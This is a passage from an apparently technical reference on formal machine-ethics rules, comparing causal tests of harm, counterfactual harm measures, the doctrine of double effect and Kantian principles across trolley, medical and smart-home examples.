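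One reply is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Each torturer then does a tiny harm to each of a thousand people, and these harms add up to as much as one torturer did in the Bad Old Days. Parfit found this plausible, but it doesn't apply to the three-person button, where a third press adds no harm at all.

He therefore also argued that an act that harms nobody can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The people who do harm together are the smallest group such that the harm would not have occurred if they had all acted differently. Requiring the smallest group excludes uninvolved bystanders. In the button case, there is no single smallest group, because the victim would have lived if any two of the three people had refrained. If we count every such pair, each person belongs to a pair that killed the victim, so each press can be wrong.

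Donald Regan, in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), proposed a rule that tells people to cooperate with whoever else is willing to cooperate. Together they should produce the best result possible, given what everyone else does. By this reference's own application, what it implies for the button depends on how many of the three are willing:

- **All three are willing.** At most one of them may press, and the victim lives.
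- **Two are willing and the third will press regardless.** Neither of the two may press, because one more press would kill the victim.
- **One is willing and the other two will press regardless.** The victim dies whatever that person does, so the rule permits pressing.

On Parfit's argument, pressing can be wrong even when only one person is willing to cooperate, since anyone who presses still takes part in a killing. Regan's rule permits pressing in that case because refraining would achieve nothing. The two views differ on whether it can be wrong to join in a harm one cannot prevent.

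Neither proposal fits a basic causal agency model, which describes a single agent's choice. Parfit's test requires action variables for all three people and interventions that change several of these variables at once. Regan's rule also requires information about who is willing to cooperate.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause

Another approach is to keep the do-no-harm principle and replace the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of *actual cause* for this kind of case. Lindner and colleagues knew of it but considered its refinements irrelevant to their purposes. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a modified version with three conditions. For variables that are true or false, a set of facts X is an actual cause of a result φ if and only if

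1. X and φ both actually hold,
2. there is a set of variables W such that φ would fail if we changed every fact in X while holding the variables in W at their actual values, and
3. no smaller part of X satisfies the other two conditions.

The set W may be empty, in which case the second condition is the but-for test. Freezing some variables lets us ignore backup causes that never took effect. The third condition removes irrelevant facts from X. If a cause consists of several facts, each is *part of a cause*.

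The following applications are this reference's own. On the boat, the crew throws the biggest person overboard, the boat stays afloat and the person dies. The equation for the person's death is c2 := a1 ∨ c1, where a1 means that the crew throws the person overboard and c1 means that the boat sinks. If c1 is held at its actual value, false, and a1 is set to false, the person is neither thrown overboard nor on a sinking boat, and lives. Throwing the person overboard is therefore an actual cause of the death, although it is not a but-for cause.

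When a man is both poisoned and shot, and the bullet kills him, the result depends on how much detail the model includes. If the only equation is "he dies if he is shot or poisoned", changing the shot alone makes no difference, whatever else we hold fixed at its actual value. The shot and the poisoning together form an actual cause of his death. Each is therefore part of a cause, and the shooter and the poisoner are treated alike even though the bullet killed him.

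To distinguish them, we can add a variable e for the poison taking effect:

- e := poisoned ∧ ¬shot
- death := shot ∨ e

In fact e is false, because the man dies before the poison works. If we hold e at false and remove the shot, he lives, so the shot is an actual cause by itself. If we remove the poison instead, the shot still kills him, so the poisoning is not a cause by itself. It is not part of a larger cause either, because the third condition excludes any set that contains the shot and something else.

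In the button case, changing one press does not save the victim, because the other two remain. Freezing the other presses only keeps them in place, and freezing the death would rule out the change we are looking for. But if we change two presses, only one is left and the victim lives. Each pair of presses is therefore an actual cause, and each single press is part of one. All three presses together are not an actual cause, because changing two is enough to save the victim.

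We could now revise the do-no-harm principle so that it forbids any action that is a cause, or part of a cause, of something bad. It would forbid the shot, all three presses, and throwing the person off the boat. The crew's only permissible option would then be to let the boat sink and all four people drown, which the Pareto principle forbids. The better test for causes therefore makes the rule more plausible in the button case but harder to accept in the boat case.

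The new definition allows omissions to be causes. Beckers and colleagues give the example of someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. But the definition does not change the verdict on refraining in a causal agency model, because the refraining variable still does not appear in any equation.

### Causes as necessary parts of a sufficient set

Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, reject both tests. They object that Halpern and Pearl's definition can involve situations that break the model's equations. In the boat example, we had to imagine that the person stays on board and the boat doesn't sink, which the equations rule out. They want a test based only on what actually happened.

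They take it from the legal scholar Richard Wright, whose NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. With the button, any two presses are sufficient and each is necessary to its pair, so each press is a cause in its own right, not merely part of one. On the boat, throwing the person overboard is sufficient for the death, and the alternative, the boat sinking, never happened. The throw is therefore a cause, and we don't have to imagine anything impossible to show this. Both applications are this report's own.

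Sarmiento and colleagues formalise the test in an *action language*, which describes how events change the state of the world over time. Some events are an agent's actions, and others happen automatically when their conditions are met. To find the causes of a result, we proceed as follows:

1. Find a minimal set of facts that was sufficient for the result.
2. Trace each fact back to the event that last made it true.
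3. If that event happened automatically, find the causes of the conditions that triggered it, and continue until the chain reaches actions or the initial state.

An event gets no credit for a fact that was already true when it happened. This is how the method deals with preemption.

In one example, a village gets its drinking water from a polluted lake. One factory makes connected speakers and another makes life-saving medicines. The medicine factory's wastewater plant is broken, so either factory's waste is enough to make the water untreatable. If the speaker factory starts production a few hours earlier, the lake is too polluted by the time the medicine factory's waste arrives, and only the speaker factory causes the shortage. If both start at the same time, both cause it. Under the but-for test, neither factory is a cause in either version, because the village would have lost its water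 even if only one of them had operated.

A do-no-harm principle based on the NESS test would forbid each factory from starting when both start together. Yet if only the medicine factory stayed closed, the village would still have no water and the patients would have no medicine. Following Wright, Sarmiento and colleagues separate the factual question of what caused an injury from that of who should be held responsible for it, and they don't claim that being a cause settles what is permissible.

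They illustrate the difference with a man strapped into an electric circuit that has three parallel switches. Someone closes one switch, and later someone else closes another while a third person turns on the power. Either closed switch would have been enough to electrocute him. Closing each switch and turning on the power are all causes. Whether the person who closed the earlier switch bears more responsibility is, in their view, a matter of policy, not causation.

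### Harm compared with a default action

The rules so far depend on whether an action causes a harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how much harm it causes, so that a rule can weigh harm against benefit. They start from the *counterfactual comparative account*, under which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. But they compare the action with a chosen default action, such as giving a placebo, instead of with its absence.

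For one person, the harm done by an action is the utility that the person would have had under the default, minus the utility that the person actually has. If the result is negative, the harm is zero and the person has benefited instead. Before the action, when the outcome is uncertain, we take the expected value:

expected harm = E[max(0, U_default − U_action)]

Expected benefit is defined in the same way as expected harm, but with the utilities of the action and the default swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the action's expected utility minus the default's.

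The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Recovery has a utility of 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment. The benefits in the table were calculated for this report.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of recovery | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
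| Expected benefit | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.1 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. Treatment 1 kills no one. The two treatments have the same expected utility, so a rule that maximises expected utility gives no reason to choose one over the other, but Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

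To represent this preference, they subtract a penalty of λ times the harm from the utility. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so Treatment 1 scores higher for any positive λ. Unlike the do-no-harm principle, this penalty allows some harm if the benefit is large enough. In a variation added for this reference, an improved Treatment 2 cures 90% and kills 10%. It scores 0.9 − 0.05λ, which is higher than Treatment 1's score if λ is less than 2.

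Richens and colleagues also prove that adjusting the utilities of outcomes isn't a general solution. Giving a death after Treatment 2 a lower utility than a death after Treatment 1 works for these numbers. But under mild assumptions, any fixed way of scoring contexts, actions and outcomes will select a needlessly harmful action in some changed environment. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and causes less expected harm.

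The difference can matter in practice. In a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on data from randomised trials, lowering the dose from the one that reduces symptoms most on average cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. These figures come from the model, not from a trial of the lower dose.

The measure assumes a single person whose utility is at stake. This reference extends it to the original trolley case by adding up the results for six people, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. Refraining then scores 1 and throwing the switch scores 5 − λ, so the rule permits throwing the switch only if λ is at most 4. The footbridge and transplant cases have the same numbers, so no value of λ permits throwing the switch but forbids pushing the person off the footbridge.

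### Choosing the default

The measured harm depends on the default action. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs he would have liked. If the default is that she gives him nothing, she does him no harm. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Choosing the default therefore requires a judgment about what Alice owes Bob, which cannot come from the measure of harm itself.

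Preemption requires a further choice about which of an action's effects to count. Suppose that Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the theft does no harm by the ordinary measure. Richens and colleagues therefore also define *path-specific* harm, which leaves out some of an action's effects. If we leave out Alice's effect on Eve, we compare the theft with a case in which neither of them steals the clubs. Bob keeps his clubs in that case, so the theft harmed him by this measure.

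By this reference's own calculation, the same method works on the boat. If we ignore the effect of throwing the person overboard on whether the boat sinks, the person would have lived under the default of refraining, so the throw did harm. But the method fails for the three-person button. No press affects the other presses, so there is no path to leave out, and the victim would have died even if any one of the three had not pressed. Each press therefore has a measured harm of 0, and the total is also 0 although someone has died.

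Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility* instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes their utility to be lower than the default. They use the Halpern–Pearl definition of cause in a contrastive form, in which doing one thing rather than another causes one outcome rather than a better one. This reference again makes its own application to the button case. If the default is the utility of staying alive, each pair of presses causes the victim's utility to fall below it, so the definition can attribute the harm to the presses together.

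Default actions and default utilities can lead to different verdicts about harm. Suppose a patient will die without treatment, with a utility of 0. One drug would cure him, for a utility of 10, but the doctor gives him a second drug that saves his life and leaves him lame, for a utility of 6 (this reference's own example). If the default action is no treatment, the doctor has done no harm. If the default utility is 10, the doctor has harmed him, because the first drug would have left him better off. Someone who uses default actions can also conclude that the doctor harmed him by making the first drug the default.

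Beckers and colleagues regard disagreement about the default as a feature of their account. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may have different defaults. In another example, a self-driving car injures its driver, Bob, by swerving into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him more severely. Bob may have a complaint if the default is that he is uninjured, since the outcome is worse than that, but he has none if the default is the collision with the stationary car, since the outcome is better.

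The definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues separates disagreements about causes from disagreements about defaults, which is useful when a court or regulator has to decide a case. A sceptic could still argue that it only renames the original dispute. Beckers and colleagues quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it. Richens and colleagues object that the definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions, and that the calculations are feasible only in simple models with few variables.

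### Recent objections to counterfactual harm

We can see what happens to a patient under the treatment he receives, but not what would have happened to him under another. A randomised trial therefore shows how many people recover in each group, but not how many of those who died would otherwise have lived. In the example of Richens and colleagues, a trial would find that 50% of patients recover without treatment and 80% recover with either treatment. Each treatment's expected harm could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.2 (this reference's own calculation), so the trial alone could not show which treatment is the harmful one.

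Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, add that minimising counterfactual harm can rank treatments in a cycle when there are more than two. They imagine a patient with latent tuberculosis and rank six outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes and their ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
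| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3. But no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients. A doctor who switches whenever another treatment would help at least as many patients as it harms would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than with no treatment.

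Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead, a standard they call *interventionist harm*. It requires no information about what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment, and its rankings can never be circular. But it loses the distinction that motivated the counterfactual measure, because two treatments with the same recovery rate score the same.

Their example counts how many patients do worse, not how much worse they do. The measure of Richens and colleagues takes the size of the harm into account and, with one fixed default, gives each treatment a single score, so it cannot produce a circle either. But if we use the ranks as utilities, all three options have the same expected utility, so switching from any default to another option brings equal benefit and harm. With a positive λ, the harm penalty then makes the default the best option, so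 the choice of default alone decides how the doctor should treat the patient (this reference's own calculation).

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) keeps the counterfactual comparison but uses it to define a "causal harm gap" based on an AI system's internal model of the world. For cases in which a baseline decision led to a harmless outcome, the gap measures the expected outcome if the system had decided differently. In the disease example, 20% of the patients who would have recovered untreated die under Treatment 2, and none do under Treatment 1 (this reference's own calculation).

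*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to several ordered treatments. When one action does better on average than another, its *harm rate* is the share of people for whom it does worse, and its *harm value* is the expected loss. With the ranks as utilities, the tuberculosis treatments all do equally well on average, so the definition applies to no pair. Sawant and Stensrud also consider a scale on which both kinds of cure are worth much more than any form of the disease. Strong antibiotics are then the best option on average, but their harm rate compared with no treatment is between 1/3 and 1/2.

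## Means and side effects: the conditions added by double effect

The principle of double effect is the best-known attempt at a rule that permits throwing the switch but forbids pushing someone off the footbridge. Neither the utilitarian principle nor the do-no-harm principle does both. Applying the principle of double effect requires information that outcomes do not contain.

### What outcomes leave out

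A *pure outcome rule* is a rule whose verdicts depend only on the list of options, the literals that hold in each option, and the utilities of those literals. The utilitarian and Pareto principles are pure outcome rules. The following claim and proof are this reference's own.

**Claim.** Let M and M′ be causal agency models with the same variables, options and utilities. Suppose that under every option, every consequence has the same truth value in M as in M′. Then a pure outcome rule permits the same options in both models.

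**Proof.** A pure outcome rule is a function of W, u and the sets cons(w) for each w in W. By assumption, all of these are the same in M and M′, so the rule returns the same verdicts for both models.

A pure outcome rule does not take the structural equations or the intention sets as inputs, so changing them does not affect its verdict if the outcomes stay the same. The trolley and footbridge models differ only in the equation for c2 and have the same outcomes, so any pure outcome rule that permits throwing the switch must also permit the push.

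The do-no-harm principle can't distinguish these two cases either, even though it uses an intervention on the action and so is not a pure outcome rule. Setting a1 to false, which represents refraining, produces the same outcome in both models.

Intentions can also differ while outcomes stay the same. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both have the same utilities and available actions, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Double effect forbids this system from hitting the dog but permits the other to do so.

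Some philosophers think this is a fault in the principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, critics such as Scanlon hold that a bad intention shows what is wrong with an agent's reasoning but does not make an otherwise permissible action impermissible.

### The five conditions

The encyclopedia article credits Thomas Aquinas with introducing the principle, in a discussion of self-defence. He argued that someone may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own life and use no more force than they need. Later Catholic writers turned this into a list of conditions, and Lindner and colleagues give a formal version with five. Let cons_a be the set of consequences that the action a causes. Then a is permissible if and only if

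1. the action is not bad in itself: u(a) ≥ 0,
2. the agent intends no bad consequence: u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended c,
3. the agent intends some good consequence: u(c) > 0 for some intended c,
4. no bad consequence is a means to a good one: there are no c and c′ such that c ⇝ c′ and u(c) < 0 < u(c′), and
5. the good outweighs the bad: u(cons_a) > 0.

The table applies these conditions to the three models of Lindner and colleagues. The verdicts are theirs, and this reference worked out the sums.

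| Condition | Throw the switch | Throw the person overboard | Lie to Mr. Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Action not bad | Holds (0) | Holds (0) | Holds (0) |
| 2. No bad consequence intended | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 3. Some good consequence intended | Holds (five live) | Holds (three live) | Holds (health) |
| 4. No bad means | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 5. Positive total | −1 + 5 = 4 | 3 | −1 + 5 = 4 |
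| Verdict | Permissible | Permissible | Forbidden |

The lie fails because Mr. Smith's false belief motivates him to exercise. If we set the belief to false, he doesn't exercise and loses his health, so a bad consequence causes a good one. If the modeller instead assigns the −1 to the act of lying, condition 4 holds, but the lie is still forbidden because condition 1 fails.

In the boat case, the total is 3, not 2, because the throw does not count as causing the biggest person's death. If that person were a strong swimmer who would survive the sinking, the throw would cause the death, but it would still satisfy condition 4 because the three others live even when we set the death to false. The total would then be 2, and double effect would permit drowning someone who would otherwise have lived (this reference's own calculation).

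Lindner and colleagues' definition of a direct consequence needs repair. It covers only variables, which leaves out negated variables such as ¬c2, the survival of the five. If the definition is taken literally, throwing the switch would total −1 and fail condition 5. Their verdict holds only if negated variables also count as consequences.

The other problem is that condition 4 forbids an action if a bad consequence causes *any* good one, even one the agent doesn't care about. Suppose that the man on the sidetrack has a niece who will inherit his house (this reference's own example). Her inheritance has the equation c3 := c1 and a utility of +1. His death causes her inheritance, so condition 4 now forbids throwing the switch. In their paper on plans, Lindner and colleagues avoid this by forbidding only bad consequences that are a means to the agent's goal. They also treat this condition as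 a separate rule, the *do-no-instrumental-harm principle*.

### Less harmful alternatives

None of the five conditions compares the action with its alternatives. If the bystander could pull an emergency brake and save all six people, throwing the switch would still meet every condition, with a total of 4 (this reference's own application). Double effect therefore permits the bystander to kill a man unnecessarily, which the utilitarian and Pareto principles both forbid.

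The traditional doctrine does not have this gap. The version in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, adds that an agent who could achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. Michael Walzer argued that agents must even accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm they foresee. A modeller could add a sixth condition that forbids an action if some alternative achieves the same goal with less harm.

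### Is refraining permissible?

Lindner and colleagues give conflicting answers about whether double effect applies to refraining. In their table, they mark it "not applicable" to refraining in all three models, and they explain in the text that applying the principle makes no sense because refraining has no direct consequences. Yet in the same text they call refraining from lying permissible because it brings nothing about, and they report that double effect permits both options in the trolley case.

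Read literally, the definition gives a third answer, that double effect forbids refraining in every model (again this reference's own calculation). The intention set for refraining contains only the action a2, so the agent intends no good consequence and condition 3 fails. Condition 5 also fails, because the sum over an empty set of consequences is 0. Under this reading, Mr. Smith's robot may neither lie nor refrain from lying.

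"Not applicable" is closest to the tradition. Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation covers actions that the agent foresees will have both a good and a bad effect, and refraining in these models has neither. A program still has to know whether it may select the option. The version that Sarmiento and colleagues summarise would settle this, because it forbids an action only if

- the action is intrinsically bad,
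- a bad consequence is a means to a good one,
- the agent intended a bad consequence, or
- the bad consequences are greater than the good ones.

None of these applies to refraining, so refraining is permissible. This version also permits an action whose good and bad consequences exactly balance, which condition 5 forbids.

### The means test

To find out whether a harm is a means, condition 4 uses an intervention on the harm instead of on the action. The test has three steps:

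1. Start from the option in which the agent acts.
2. Set the harm to false, leave the action in place and recompute the other consequences.
3. If the good result disappears, the harm was a means to it. If the good result remains, the harm was a side effect.

In the trolley case, the equation c2 := ¬a1 makes whether the five die depend only on the action, so the man's death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, the equation c2 := ¬c1 means that the five die if the man survives. His death is therefore a means to saving them, and condition 4 forbids the push.

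In the published footbridge model, pushing also has a utility of −1, which violates condition 1. The principle would therefore forbid the push even without the means condition (condition 4). The verdict depends on condition 4 alone only if pushing has a utility of 0.

Thomson, in *The Trolley Problem*, described a variant that poses a problem for this test. The sidetrack rejoins the main track, so a diverted trolley would still reach the five if the man on the sidetrack were not heavy enough to stop it. In this reference's own model, c1 := a1 and c2 := ¬a1 ∨ ¬c1, so the five live only if the bystander diverts the trolley and it hits the man.

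| Situation | Trolley: do the five die? | Footbridge: do the five die? | Loop: do the five die? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts, the man dies | No | No | No |
| Agent refrains, the man lives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent acts, the man lives | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent refrains, the man dies | Yes | No | Yes |

The three models agree in the top two rows, which are the only rows that describe options. The means test uses the row in which the agent acts and the man lives. In the loop case, the five die in that row, so the man's death is a means and double effect forbids throwing the switch.

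Many people find this hard to accept. Thomson thought that a stretch of track behind the man could not make a major moral difference, and many moral philosophers believe the case refutes double effect as an explanation of our intuitions about trolleys.

The loop and the footbridge differ only in the bottom row. If the man fell off the bridge by accident, his body would stop the trolley. If he died on the loop while the switch was in its original position, the trolley would still hit the five. The double-effect verdict on acting does not depend on this row, so it must be the same for the loop and the footbridge, just as the utilitarian verdict must be the same for the footbridge and the trolley.

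Frances Kamm proposed a *doctrine of triple effect* for such cases. As Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe it, an agent may use a harm as a means if the agent does not explicitly intend it. In a causal agency model, this means dropping condition 4. If the survival of the five is the agent's only intended consequence, throwing the switch on the loop and pushing the man off the footbridge are then both permissible (this reference's own application). To separate the cases, the modeller would need a reason to list the man's death as intended on the footbridge but not on the loop.

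One can also reject the intuition that turning the trolley is permissible in the loop case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 2008 Thomson herself had concluded that a bystander may not throw the switch even in the original case. If she is right, the loop case is no longer a counterexample to double effect, but double effect is too permissive in the original case, since it allows the bystander to throw the switch.

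### The smart home that would not evacuate

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, by Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, describes a failure of double effect in software. A smart home running Juno, the re-implementation of HERA, can turn on the lights and attempt to evacuate the residents. There is a fire and it is dark outside. The equations are:

- lights_on := turn_lights_on
- people_can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight
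- people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ people_can_see
- people_are_safe := people_leave_house ∨ ¬danger_in_house

Safety has a utility of +10. Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses resources, and nothing else has a utility. The intended consequence of an evacuation attempt is that people leave the house, and the intended consequence of turning on the lights is that the lights are on. In this model the home can also do both things or neither. This reference calculated the totals:

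| Option | Do people get out? | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 0 |
| Lights only | No | −1 |
| Evacuation attempt only | No, they can't see | 0 |
| Both | Yes | −1 + 10 = 9 |

The utilitarian principle requires the home to light the way out, but double effect forbids it because, as Dennis and Fisher explain, the lights are both a negative consequence and a causal means to the evacuation. Condition 4 fails because, if we set lights_on to false, nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. Dennis and Fisher admit that they had not fully grasped the conditions when they wrote the model, and argue that many other people would have missed the problem too.

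In the printed model, conditions 2 and 3 fail as well as condition 4. Condition 2 fails because the lights being on is an intended consequence with a utility of −1. Condition 3 fails because the only other intended consequence, that people leave the house, has no utility of its own. Safety, the only good thing in the model, is not on the list of intentions. The evacuation therefore meets only conditions 1 and 5.

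The other three options also fail, since none has an intended good consequence or a positive total. The principle therefore permits none of the options. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on Juno, specifies that the system does nothing if it finds no permissible action. With that default, the home would leave the residents in the fire.

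Dennis and Fisher report that the developers could not agree on how to fix the example. They are moving towards the view that resource consumption should be a separate consequence of the lights being on. We can write this as electricity_used := lights_on, assigning the utility of −1 to electricity_used and 0 to the lights. If we set electricity_used to false, the lights stay on and people still get out, so the harm is now a side effect and condition 4 holds. Condition 2 also holds, because having the lights on, which is intended, is no longer bad.

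Condition 3 still fails, so this change alone does not save the residents. The modeller must also list safety as an intended consequence or give leaving the house a positive utility. The 2021 model already had both repairs, since its −1 was on electricity consumption and safety was the system's goal.

A more general problem with the proposed change is that it can be made for almost any harm. Suppose that Mr. Smith's false belief has a utility of 0 and causes a further consequence, "the robot has betrayed his trust", with a utility of −1 (this reference's own variation). Nothing good depends on the betrayal, so the lie now meets all five conditions. It also isn't clear that the electricity use is an effect of the light being on. A lamp shines because it draws current, so an equally natural model has lights_on := electricity_used, which makes the electricity use, with its utility of −1, a means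 again.

Another repair would change the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents double effect as a principle about grave harms, such as deaths, and notes that surgeons and dentists may harm people as a means to a good end. A version of the principle could allow a harmful means but require a larger benefit to justify it. This reference's own sketch replaces condition 4 with a requirement that the total still be positive when a harm that serves as a means is counted k times. It also corrects the home's intentions as above, by removing the lights from the list.

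The evacuation then scores 10 − k and the push scores 5 − k. If k is at least 5 and less than 10, the evacuation is permissible but pushing the man to save five people is not. With ten people on the track, the push is also permissible for any k in this range, which anyone who thinks the prohibition on pushing is absolute would reject.

### The problem of closeness

Moving a harm one step downstream also changes the verdict on the footbridge. In the planning model of Lindner and colleagues, the big man is either "on the bridge" or "dead on the track". The value "dead on the track" combines two facts, his death and the position of his body. In this reference's own model, we can separate them. Let b mean that his body blocks the track:

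- b := a1
- c1 := b (he dies)
- c2 := ¬b (the five die)

If we set c1 to false and leave b true, the man's body still stops the trolley and the five live, so his death is now a side effect. If pushing has a utility of 0 and the agent intends only to save the five, all five conditions of double effect hold and the push is permitted. The agent can truthfully claim to need the man's body but not his death. The boat case is similar, since the other passengers are saved because the biggest person's weight leaves the boat, not because that person drowns.

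The *problem of closeness* is that some harms are so close to what the agent uses that it seems artificial to call them side effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two traditional cases. Defenders of double effect have held that a doctor may remove a pregnant woman's cancerous uterus, foreseeing the death of the fetus, but may not perform an abortion to save her life. Critics ask why the death is not a side effect in both cases, or part of the means in both. The article reports that no clear resolution has emerged.

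A modeller might reply that a trolley can't stop against someone's body without crushing it, so b should have a negative utility of its own. Condition 4 then fails again. But the modeller must now divide the man's injury and his death between two variables without counting the same harm twice, and the verdict still depends on someone noticing that b is harmful.

Modellers may also choose the description that gives the verdict they already favour. Psychological research by Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. The encyclopedia article suggests comparing a bystander who diverts a trolley onto a man to save five people with one who does so to save a rare wildflower. Someone who calls the death intended only in the wildflower case has used a moral judgment to decide what counts as a side effect, but the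 principle requires this to be settled before any moral judgment is made.

Warren Quinn proposed replacing the distinction between means and side effects with one between *direct* and *indirect* agency. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and they are harmed partly as a result, even if the harm itself isn't useful. The push is direct even when b and c1 are separate variables, because the agent uses the man's presence on the track. Throwing the switch is indirect, because the five would be just as safe if the sidetrack were empty.

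Quinn's test requires more benefit to justify direct agency than indirect agency, but it does not forbid direct agency outright. It also classifies some admired acts as direct. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others involves himself in the explosion because his body will absorb it. If we think he acts permissibly, we need some other explanation, such as his consent.

### Two readings of "treated as a means"

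To apply a test like Quinn's, a model must record who is involved in what. Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian causal agency models do this by replacing utilities with a set P of *moral patients*, the people who matter in the situation, and a relation K that lists which actions and consequences affect which patients, positively or negatively. Each action also has a set of goals.

The rule comes from Kant's demand that we never treat anyone merely as a means but always also as an end. A patient is *treated as an end* if some goal of the action affects them positively and no goal affects them negatively. For "treated as a means", Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions:

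- **Reading 1:** the action causes something that affects the patient and that in turn causes one of the goals.
- **Reading 2:** the action causes something that affects the patient.

An action is permissible if and only if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. Anyone who is a means under Reading 1 is also a means under Reading 2, so Reading 2 is at least as strict.

In the trolley case, the death of the man on the sidetrack affects him but does not cause the survival of the five, so under Reading 1 he is not a means and the bystander may pull the lever. Under Reading 2 he is a means, because pulling the lever causes his death. Pulling it is then forbidden, since none of the bystander's goals benefits the man. Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is closer to the ordinary meaning of the phrase and Reading 2 is closer to what some people expect of a Kantian ethics, but they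 leave the choice to the modeller.

Two of their other examples show how the rule differs from double effect. In the first, Bob has his leg amputated to save his life. The amputation affects him negatively and is a means to his survival, but survival benefits him, so he is also an end. Both readings therefore permit the amputation. By contrast, Lindner and Bentzen interpret double effect as never allowing a bad means. In the second example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because her happiness will make Celia happy. Everyone benefits, so the utilitarian principle and double effect permit this, but both Kantian readings forbid it because Alice's happiness is not among Bob's goals. If he adds it to his goals, the action becomes permissible.

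The footbridge and loop verdicts in the next table are original to this report. They assume that blocking the track or being hit by the trolley affects the man.

| Case | Double effect | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley: throw the switch | Permissible | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Footbridge, death as the means | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Footbridge, body as the means | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |
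| Loop: throw the switch | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Amputation | Forbidden | Permissible | Permissible |
| Flowers for Alice | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Reading 1 handles the problem of closeness better than double effect because it depends only on whether the useful event affects the man, as b plainly does, and not on whether the event is harmful. It also permits the smart home's evacuation, since the residents benefit from the goal and the electricity has no interests of its own.

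However, Reading 1 also depends on how the case is modelled. An action trivially counts as a but-for cause of itself, and Lindner and Bentzen allow the action to be the thing that affects the patient. In their trolley model, K lists only the death of the man on the sidetrack as affecting him, not the pulling of the lever. If we add that entry, pulling the lever both affects him and causes the goal, so he becomes a means and Reading 1 forbids pulling the lever (this reference's own observation). Their model of a false promise does include such an entry, in which borrowing money affects the lender negatively.

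The rule is also very demanding. Lindner and Bentzen point out that it requires a passenger to count the taxi driver's earnings among their goals, and requires someone who fights off a murderer to aim at keeping the murderer out of jail.

A poster by Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018), *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, describes a household case in which three principles recommend three different actions. A mother has not yet wrapped her Christmas presents. A video game would keep her child quiet, but playing it would be bad for the child.

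- **Utilitarian principle:** turn on the game. The mother will then watch her favourite television show, which has a higher utility than wrapping presents.
- **Kantian principle:** turn on the game and remind her about the presents. The child is a means to the quiet but benefits from the wrapping.
- **Double effect:** do nothing, because both other options use a bad effect to obtain a good one.

The Kantian principle and double effect only rule actions out, so a system may need another rule to choose among the permitted actions. Dennis and colleagues found that on an ordinary evening, with the children quiet, a smart home using the Kantian principle was as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. They therefore used a utilitarian reasoner to choose among the actions that the principle permitted.

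### Removing the person instead of the harm

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalise double effect in a different language, the deontic cognitive event calculus. It describes how events change conditions over time, and has operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. An action satisfies their version if

- **F1:** the background assumptions do not imply that the agent ought not to do it,
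- **F2:** its net utility up to the horizon exceeds the threshold γ,
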